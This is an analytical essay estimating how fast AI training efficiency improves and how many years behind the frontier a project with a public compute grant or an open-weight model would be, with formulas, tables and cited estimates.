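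Ho's best guess in his February 2026 post was that the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said his numbers might change from day to day. He went above the older 3× figure partly because of reasoning models, which he and a colleague had estimated gave a one-off gain of about 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. He got a lower figure, 2× to 5× a year, when he checked gpt-oss-20b, the small OpenAI model that beats GPT-3 with similar training compute.

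### What drives the gains

Ho also thought his own figure looked suspicious. Nearly six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, and 10× a year over that time would compound to a factor of about a million. The two models' designs do not differ enough to explain a factor that large.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains by training small models, swapping out one component at a time, and measuring how much extra compute the model needed to do equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. All the tested improvements together reduced it by 7.9×, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding published estimates for untested improvements still left the total below 100×, while Epoch AI's 2024 estimate implied 22,000× for the same period.

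Most of the difference came from two changes that help more as models get bigger. The first was replacing an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, with the transformer. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gap grows to 352 times. The second change came from 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting this cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at that scale.

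In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360× gain between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year. The two changes contributed 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The 3,360× figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, about ten thousand times less than the scale of interest. The team also left out reinforcement learning and any innovation after mid-2023.

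Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who stresses that he has no experience training language models, went further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argued that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised compute efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He first estimated 3× to 5×, but raised the figure after commenters named newer techniques, including Muon, a training method that may account for 2× alone.

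Byrnes tested his view on nanochat, which reproduces GPT-2. An earlier version cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than OpenAI's run. He split the saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that uses chips more fully, and 8× from better training text. He guessed these factors to fit the total. Only the algorithms and the text reduce the number of operations needed, so on his split the efficiency gain is 40× in seven years, or about 1.7× a year.

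An experiment by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), supports the large role he gave to text. They chose a published model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Over the period, better text improved compute efficiency 12× and better recipes improved it 3.7×. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total, well short of the 44× that the separate gains would give if they multiplied.

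Training text may not keep improving. Most of the datasets Patel and Han used are increasingly careful selections from the same web crawl, and selection can improve the text only so much.

Text quality may also explain why Gopher, which Google's DeepMind trained in 2021, matches two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark despite using roughly a tenth of the compute. A commenter who raised this with Byrnes took it as evidence that DeepMind had better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much book text. Either way, two teams with access to published methods and public text were still well behind DeepMind two years later.

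Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a similar rate in the records of enthusiasts who compete to train a small GPT-2-like model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. With the training text and model size held constant, the records imply that the compute needed fell by about 1.6× a year.

All these experiments give 2.1× a year or less, while comparisons of released models mostly give 3× to 20×. The results are compatible because the pre-training experiments leave out reinforcement learning, expert-written examples and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), all of which reduce the compute a follower needs. Released models benefit from these methods and from benchmark tuning. Distillation also makes the efficiency gain look larger than it is, because the follower's compute total excludes what was used to train the stronger model.

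### Gains at the size of a grant

If new training methods help more at larger scale, small training runs gain less from them than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP became 3,360× more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A run of 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained only 20×, or about 1.3× a year, which is slower than hardware improved. They conclude that large developers have benefited more from new algorithms than small developers have.

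A British Gateway grant happens to provide the same 1.3 × 10²² FLOP that appears in the reconstruction, so even a newcomer's allocation is large enough for transformers to show most of their advantage. It is still roughly ten thousand times smaller than a frontier run, and nobody has published experiments showing which recent innovations need 10²⁶ FLOP before they help. If many do, a rate measured among the largest models will overstate what a grant can achieve.

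A project can also collect each gain only once. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction are standard practice, so a new project gets them by default, but the companies it is trying to catch got them too. Gundlach and colleagues give an example using mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the model works on each token. A series of increasingly large models of this kind shows a gain over LSTMs that grows 63% a year, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×. The second comparison is the relevant one for a project hoping to reproduce GPT-4, since OpenAI already had transformers.

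Direct evidence for training runs the size of a large grant is mixed. In one check, Ho and colleagues held compute roughly constant and measured how much capability rose each year. Around 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the largest standard British grant, it rose by 0.3 to 0.4 units a year. With their *k* of 0.168, that equals an efficiency gain of 6× to 11× a year. But they had only four to eight models at each compute level.

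*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable at each level of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, which suggests that the best score at a given level of compute changed little. The clear exception was mathematics, where scores at a given level of compute rose steadily. This fits the heavy use of reinforcement learning for mathematics in recent years.

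Small runs do have some advantages. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of training text matters more for small models than for large ones, because small models can store less of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that academic groups also work on methods that make the most of small runs. These methods get less attention than frontier methods, but every grant holder can use them.

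### A forecast that came due in September 2026

Scher attached a testable forecast to his estimate. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to train a model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critical commenter on his post declined to bet but predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 12.7× fall, which is close to Scher's forecast despite their long argument about the rate.

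The forecast cannot be tested as written, because Artificial Analysis has released new versions of its index since December 2025, and a score of 65 on a newer version does not represent the same capability. To test it fairly, someone would have to run the old set of ten benchmarks on the small models of 2026 and estimate their training compute, which many developers do not publish. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, includes no new estimate of training efficiency after Ho's February 2026 post.

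Even a correct score would have settled little, because Scher's 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, that is about 15,000 to 1.5 million GPU-hours, or roughly the range from a British Rapid Access grant to the maximum under the open access call. His central figure comes to about 146,000 GPU-hours. The forecast also extrapolated a trend from lower scores to a level where he had only one model. At a score of 60, the nearest level with a trend line, the line was based on two models and showed the required compute falling by only 5.7× a year.

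### Four rates for calculating the lag

Any calculation of the lag has to assume a rate, and four values cover most of the evidence.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for the compute needed to halve | Fall in compute needed over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 32 months | 2.2× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 27× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1,000× |
| 20× | 2.8 months | 8,000× |

Byrnes's estimate for core algorithms and Gundlach and colleagues' figure for very small runs support the low rate of 1.3×. This rate assumes that a project gains nothing from better text, reinforcement learning or other people's models. That is too pessimistic for a real project, since good text collections are free to download, but it covers the case where nearly all the gains turn out to depend on frontier scale or private data.

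A rate of 3× suits a project that trains a model from scratch with published methods and public text. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate is close to this, as is the 3.5× that Mertens and colleagues found for improvements shared by the whole field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines three estimates for training with one for running models and gets about 2.5×, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that 3× may be somewhat high for pre-training alone.

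The most reasonable central value for catching up by any available means is 10×, because followers also use the rest of the toolkit, including post-training and material written by stronger models. It is Ho's best guess and the median of the direct estimates he and his colleagues made in 2025. An inexperienced team may fall short of it.

The high rate is Scher's 20× a year rather than his 57× average, which depends heavily on a few extreme lines and is much higher than his own overall view. Benchmark tuning probably inflates even the 20×, and he offered it only for the past couple of years and the year ahead. Over five years it would compound to a factor of 3.2 million, more than any known combination of better text, algorithms and distillation can explain. The rate is therefore more believable for a lag of a year or two than for a longer one.

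## How many years behind the frontier can one allocation train a model?

A project that trains a model from scratch would be about one to six years behind the frontier, depending on the size of its allocation and the annual efficiency gain. At a gain of 3× a year, a British Gateway grant of 10,000 GPU-hours is enough to train a model about as capable as the frontier models of 4.2 years ago. The lag is 2.3 years for the largest standard British grant (1.4 million GPU-hours) and 1.5 years for the whole of Isambard-AI over 90 days. Most of the factors this calculation omits would put real projects further behind.

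### A formula for the lag

The calculation uses the training compute of a frontier model today (*F*) and the allocation (*A*), both in FLOP. It also uses the factor by which frontier training compute grows each year (*c*) and the efficiency gain (*e*).

A frontier model from *L* years ago used *F*/*c*ᴸ. Methods have improved since then, so a model of the same capability now needs only *F*/(*c* × *e*)ᴸ. The lag is the value of *L* at which that amount equals the allocation:

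*L* = ln(*F*/*A*) / ln(*c* × *e*)

Because *F* is fixed at today's value, faster growth in frontier compute gives a shorter lag. If frontier compute has been growing quickly, it was much lower two years ago, and a modest allocation can match that earlier level. The growth will lengthen the lag later, because next year's *F* will be larger.

Because the lag depends logarithmically on *F* and *A*, it is fairly insensitive to errors in them. At an efficiency gain of 3× a year, a tenfold error in either changes the lag by about ten months. The change is seven months at 10× a year and fifteen months at 1.3×.

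### The size of a frontier training run

Companies rarely publish *F*. The largest training run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released that model in July 2025, and stronger models have come out since. If frontier compute has kept growing fivefold a year since then, a frontier run would now use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Estimates based on the companies' hardware are lower. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* started from the 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity that each leading company had in late 2025. About 300 megawatts of that would power 200,000 H100s, which could perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation. The contributor estimated roughly 10²⁷ FLOP each for Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong,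 gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model that it identifies as probably Mythos 5.

The lags below assume a frontier training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is between the last published estimate, for Grok 4, and the trend. At an efficiency gain of 3×, every lag would be three months shorter using the Grok 4 estimate and seven months longer using the trend figure.

The uncertainty is wider than that range, because the Grok 4 estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 30. At 3× a year, an error of that size in *F* would move the lag by 1.3 years, which is a lot for the larger allocations.

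### Lags for three allocations

The largest standard British grant is 1.4 million GPU-hours, which supplies 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour. A frontier run of 10²⁷ FLOP is about 550 times larger. Frontier compute grows 5× a year, and if efficiency improves 3× a year, *c* × *e* is 15. The lag is therefore ln(550) / ln(15) = 6.31 / 2.71 = 2.33 years, or two years and four months.

Working forwards gives the same answer. On the 5× trend, a frontier run 2.33 years ago used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Efficiency gains since then have cut the compute needed to train an equivalent model about 13-fold, to 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the size of the grant.

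| Allocation | *e* = 1.3 | *e* = 3 | *e* = 10 | *e* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway, 10,000 GPU-hours | 6.0 years | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2.4 years |
| Largest standard UK grant, 1.4 million GPU-hours | 3.4 years | 2.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 years |
| All of Isambard-AI for 90 days, 11.8 million GPU-hours | 2.2 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |

Uncertainty about the efficiency gain matters as much as the size of the grant. At a gain of 3×, a grant 140 times larger than a Gateway grant cuts the lag by 1.8 years. Keeping the Gateway grant but raising the assumed gain from 3× to 20× cuts it by almost exactly the same amount.

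The growth rate of frontier compute is better measured than the rate of efficiency gains. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the lag for the largest standard grant is 2.5 years at 4× growth and 2.2 years at 6×.

Converting GPU-hours to FLOP may slightly exaggerate the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which implies about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour, 1.5 times the rate used here for public grants. The LessWrong estimate implies about 3 × 10¹⁸ because it counts 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Running 200,000 H100s for three months takes 432 million GPU-hours, about 310 times the largest standard grant. Using that ratio instead of 550 reduces the lag at 3× from 2.3 years to 2.1. The shorter lag applies only if the project's team can also train in 8-bit arithmetic, which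 requires care to avoid damaging the model.

### Which past models could a grant match?

To interpret a lag of 2.3 years, readers need to know what the frontier looked like 2.3 years ago. The calculation can also start from real models, by dividing each model's training compute by the efficiency gains since its release and checking whether the result fits inside a grant. The table does this for December 2026, using training compute from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and, for Grok 4, the estimate above.

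| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours to match it now, *e* = 3 | GPU-hours to match it now, *e* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 270,000 | 3,000 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 million | 80,000 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 49 million | 5.6 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 82 million | 15 million |

At a gain of 3×, the largest standard British grant could in principle train a GPT-4 equivalent five times over, but not quite a GPT-4o equivalent. The best model it could train would therefore fall between the two, closer to GPT-4o, and users would find it similar to what ChatGPT offered paying customers in late 2023 or early 2024.

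At the same gain of 3× a year, a Gateway grant could not train a GPT-4 equivalent. PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, is a better match. It had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. Matching it now would take about 11,500 GPU-hours. If the gain is 10× a year, a Gateway grant is enough to train three GPT-4 equivalents.

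These comparisons give slightly longer lags than the formula does because frontier compute has not grown smoothly. If the frontier is now 10²⁷ FLOP and has grown 5× a year, it was about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in March 2023, but GPT-4 used more than eight times that. Either today's frontier runs are well above 10²⁷ FLOP, or frontier compute has grown by only about 2.8× a year since GPT-4.

Both possibilities lengthen the lag by a similar amount. For the largest standard grant at an efficiency gain of 3×, the lag is 3.0 years if growth is 2.8× a year and *F* is 10²⁷. If *F* is 5 × 10²⁷, growth since GPT-4 is 4.3× a year and the lag is 3.1 years. So 2.3 years is probably too short at that efficiency gain, and three years is a better estimate.

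### The biggest runs and the best models

The formula also assumes that the frontier model is the one with the most training compute, which has often been false. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4 did, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, according to Epoch AI. The fivefold yearly growth comes from the largest runs, and the largest runs did not always produce the best models. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

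This bias favours the project, because matching a smaller model takes less compute. If the best models of September 2025 used three times GPT-4's compute, the top of that range, matching one now with a 3× efficiency gain would take about 13 million GPU-hours. That is slightly more than Isambard-AI could supply in 90 days. Matching Grok 4, which is two months older, would take 82 million.

The bias also makes separate values for *c* and *e* less reliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the most likely explanation. If he is right, *c* was well below 5 in that year and *e* was high. The formula uses only their product, so the errors partly cancel, provided that public projects can get the better data too.

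### Experiments, deadlines and reinforcement learning

*F* counts only the final training run, so *A* should as well. Leading companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), also by Ho. The run of 432 million GPU-hours would cost less than $900 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers.

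Followers need fewer experiments than leaders, but they still need many. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final runs, even though they can copy much from American companies. Ho takes this as evidence that copying does not remove the cost of research. At an efficiency gain of 3×, a public project that used half of its hours for experiments would add three months to its lag, and one that used nine-tenths, which is closer to commercial practice, would add ten months.

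The project's duration also adds to the lag. The formula assumes the team can use its allocation today with today's best methods, but a team has to choose most of its methods before the main run starts. If preparation and the run take six months, the frontier models the team set out to match are six months older when it finishes, so the lag grows by six months. The largest British grants last up to a year.

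If a project with the largest standard grant spent half its hours on experiments and took six months, its lag behind the frontier would rise from 2.3 years to 3.1 at an efficiency gain of 3×, and from 1.6 years to 2.3 at 10×.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so an allocation provides less computation than its size suggests. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report of a language model that took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP to train, reports average utilisation of 21% on up to 512 chips in the main phase of training, and well below 10% in post-training. Post-training used 4,000 GPU-hours and performed 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 9 × 10¹⁶ per GPU-hour. That is about a fourteenth of the rate assumed for public grants, though slower chips probably explain some of the difference.

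A team that split its hours evenly between pre-training and reinforcement learning at EngGPT2's rate would lose nearly half of its FLOP, but would probably still end up with a better model. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model that competes with OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's guess for o1 is ten times as much. The efficiency gain of 10× a year already includes savings like this, so it is too high for a project that skips reinforcement learning.

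### Methods, staff and data

The formula gives every project the full efficiency gain, but a public team gets only what it can read about, copy or work out. Copying can be quick. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But AlphaFold 2 needed little compute by the standards of language models, which made it a much easier target for academics.

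Some methods also help only those with a lot of compute. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports his University of Chicago team's tests on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three well-known improvements that work at any size together cut the compute needed by about 3.5×. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave almost no benefit in training. Published estimates put the gains from methods that need scale, above all the transformer, at 10× to 50× or more.

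Josephson's experiments were much smaller than any public grant, and his classification relies on published reports for the large-scale gains. If many newer methods need runs larger than a Gateway grant allows, the Gateway row in the table of lags understates the lag.

The effect of staff on the lag is harder to calculate. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Ho, about twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for local prices. No university laboratory can match either salary. If an inexperienced team needs ten times as much compute as a leading one for the same result, its lag grows by ten months at a gain of 3×. The 60-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found between Microsoft's models and those of small developers would add a year and a half.

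Data is probably the larger obstacle. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars. A public project can use free web text, which has improved a great deal, and data written by its own staff. It can also generate some data with stronger models, if their owners' terms allow it.

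### Two runs that test the formula

DeepSeek-V3 is a private model, but its compute is well documented and lies between the largest standard British grant and a whole national machine. When DeepSeek released it in December 2024, the largest training run with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Taking that as *F* and DeepSeek's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP as *A*, the formula predicts a lag of one year at an efficiency gain of 3× and eight months at 10×. DeepSeek reported benchmark scores on a par with GPT-4o, which was seven months old. The 10× rate was therefore about right or a little low for one of the most skilled teams in the world.

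The comparison with Meta shows how much the team matters. Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before DeepSeek-V3, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, as Josephson notes, while DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million on slightly inferior chips. Five months of progress at 3× a year would explain a saving of 1.6×, but the actual saving was 11×. DeepSeek did the hard work of finding out which methods worked at that size, and it published most of them, so later projects can use them.

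Apertus, the Swiss public model, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gives a less favorable result. Measured from its release in September 2025, with Grok 4 as the frontier, the formula gives a lag of 1.6 years at 3×, which would put Apertus level with the best models of early 2024. Its developers claimed only that it rivaled other open models on multilingual tests, so the real lag was probably longer. Some of that lag may come from their decisions to exclude text whose owners objected and to devote a large share of the training to languages other than English.

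### A projection from 2024

The best-known earlier estimate of this gap in years is Scharre (2024), *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Scharre worked in dollars, assuming that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months (2.7× a year) and that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years (1.4× a year). Together these cut the cost of training a given capability by about 3.7× a year, or roughly 740× over five years, which he rounded to 1,000×.

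His main example was GPT-4. He estimated that its final training run cost $50 million in 2022 and projected that an equivalent would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 by 2026. The 2024 projection has held up well. In December 2024, DeepSeek valued the final training run for V3 at $5.6 million, and V3 was clearly better than the original GPT-4.

The 2026 figure is harder to judge. At $3 a GPU-hour, $250,000 buys about 83,000 hours, which would be enough to train a GPT-4 equivalent if efficiency has improved by an average of 4.1× a year since March 2023. That rate is well within the range the evidence supports, and a rate of 10× a year would bring the cost down to $9,000. Hardware has improved slightly faster than he assumed. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Combined with an efficiency gain of 3× a year, that makes the five-year fall in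 cost about 1,800×, so his thousandfold figure now looks cautious.

Scharre's projection of frontier compute was too high for 2024 but nearly matches the LessWrong estimates for 2026. He expected a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2024, but the earliest model above that level on Epoch AI's list is Grok 3, from February 2025. His main projection, in which spending growth gradually slows, has 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 and 2.6 × 10²⁷ in 2027. Growth at a constant rate between those points would reach about 1.1 × 10²⁷ in 2026.

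His projection was much less accurate for actors without access to new chips, by whom he mainly meant Chinese companies under American export controls. He projected that they would trail the frontier by two to three years, but in October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models on a combined measure of cyber capabilities.

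His estimate missed mostly because of his assumptions, which he stated openly. He modelled export controls that worked perfectly and left Chinese companies with nothing better than the chips of 2020. In reality, as he noted, Nvidia had already sold them about 100,000 chips of later, slightly weakened designs, and they could also smuggle chips or rent them abroad. His calculation also left out Chinese companies' training on the outputs of American models. His two-to-three-year estimate of the effect of a complete cut-off therefore remains untested.

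One of his supporting calculations is also wrong under its own assumptions. He wrote that a model costing a restricted company over $10 billion in 2026 would cost it about $50 million by 2030 through better methods alone. Halving every 8.4 months reduces a cost about 53-fold in four years, so the result should be around $190 million. His 200-fold reduction also requires better chips, which the scenario rules out. With better methods alone, a restricted company would need more than an extra year to reach $50 million.

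Scharre's range of two to three years fits the holder of a large public grant, but for a different reason. A grant holder in Bristol has modern chips but a few hundred times fewer GPU-hours than a frontier run uses. In a brief discussion of public computing, Scharre thought the National AI Research Resource, then starting as a pilot, could soften the effect of rising training costs on academics but would not change the underlying trend.

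## Does starting from an open-weight model shorten the lag?

Starting from an open-weight model shortens the lag from years to months, because someone else has already done most of the training. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a project that trains from scratch on the largest standard British grant would be at least 2.3 years behind the frontier, and one with a Gateway grant would be more than four years behind. A project that downloads the best open-weight model starts between three and ten months behind, depending on the estimate.

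Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, that is about 7.5 million GPU-hours, more than five times the largest standard British grant and about 750 times a Gateway grant. A project that downloads the model avoids this computation, as well as the experiments, failed runs and data purchases that came before the final run.

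The lag therefore depends on how soon companies publish open models that match the closed ones, and it is the same for a doctoral student and a national laboratory, whatever the size of their allocations. The allocation matters afterwards, when the project needs compute to run the model or train it further.

### The gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI has measured the gap twice with its capabilities index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model from June. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an Artificial Analysis index to compare release dates up to December. The 4.3-month gap between o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 comes from a comparison of 17 benchmarks, which separated public benchmarks from private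 ones, whose owners keep the questions mostly secret.

| Measurement | Models or period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, public ones | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
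| Comparison of 17 benchmarks, private ones | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, tests in five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI, overall capabilities | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

Epoch's four-month lag is a daily average, and it uses a lenient test of whether an open model has caught up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. The lag becomes six months if the open model must score strictly higher.

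Raschka measured an open-weight model's lag as the time between the publication of its weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 and matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no open model had done better. On their release days, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and DeepSeek-R1 130. A model's lag is always shortest on its release day, so Epoch's daily average is a better guide for a project that cannot time its start to a release.

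The choice of tests makes a larger difference. The 17-benchmark team set score thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the delay between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. The delays were almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. The most likely reason is that open-model developers tune their models to public benchmarks or fail to keep the questions out of their training data.

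The team also gave reasons the private figure could be too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect secret questions, and a badly configured host lowers the score. Some makers of closed models have had access to questions from supposedly private tests. The first model to cross a threshold often does so partly by luck, which favours closed models because testers usually run more of them.

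CAISI's results suggest that bad hosting is not the main cause. Its staff ran both Chinese models on servers they controlled and checked the set-up by reproducing some of the developers' own scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro still looked about eight months behind, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report.

CAISI combined its tests using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 14 times the odds.

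That gap arises partly because the public tests have become too easy, which makes open models look stronger than they are. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 96 to 97% right and GPT-5.5 got 96 to 100%, leaving almost no room for a difference to appear. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2's developer placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

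A few other measurements fall in the same range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. It also put the gap on Epoch's index at five points on 1 September 2026, down from an average of eight earlier in the year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. That is close to the cyber gap Barry measured in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

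A lag of six to eight months is the safer assumption for a project doing practical work, since its tasks will resemble the private tests more than the public ones. Users have noticed the difference too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work.

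### How the makers of open models keep up

Most leading open models come from companies with far less computing power than the frontier developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to an April 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Anson Ho. Ho asked whether such companies could make up a tenfold shortfall by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. A method can close the gap only if it helps the smaller company more than the larger one.

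Ho doubted that smaller companies have an advantage in inventing new methods. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to find ways to use less compute, and DeepSeek has produced several influential techniques. But large companies can run more experiments, and some methods bring bigger gains at larger scale. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that predict how those models improve with size, and reasoning models.

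Copying is faster. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training compute. Ho had heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of the announcement. But a follower that learned a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for its own training run, during which the leader would keep improving its models. Large companies also copy, and open models are the easiest to copy.

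Distillation favours the smaller company most clearly. In the original, stricter sense of the term, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token, not just the teacher's finished text. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 as a teacher for smaller Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had already trained. The table gives scores on a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

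| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model keeps nearly all of the teacher's score on MATH but loses 24 points on AIME and 22 on GPQA. Ho estimated that distillation gives only a several-fold saving in pre-training compute on GPQA, whereas the MATH score alone would suggest a saving of orders of magnitude.

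The evidence for broader abilities is thin. Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treated the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models are further evidence. They are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time in head-to-head votes. But the mini models do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

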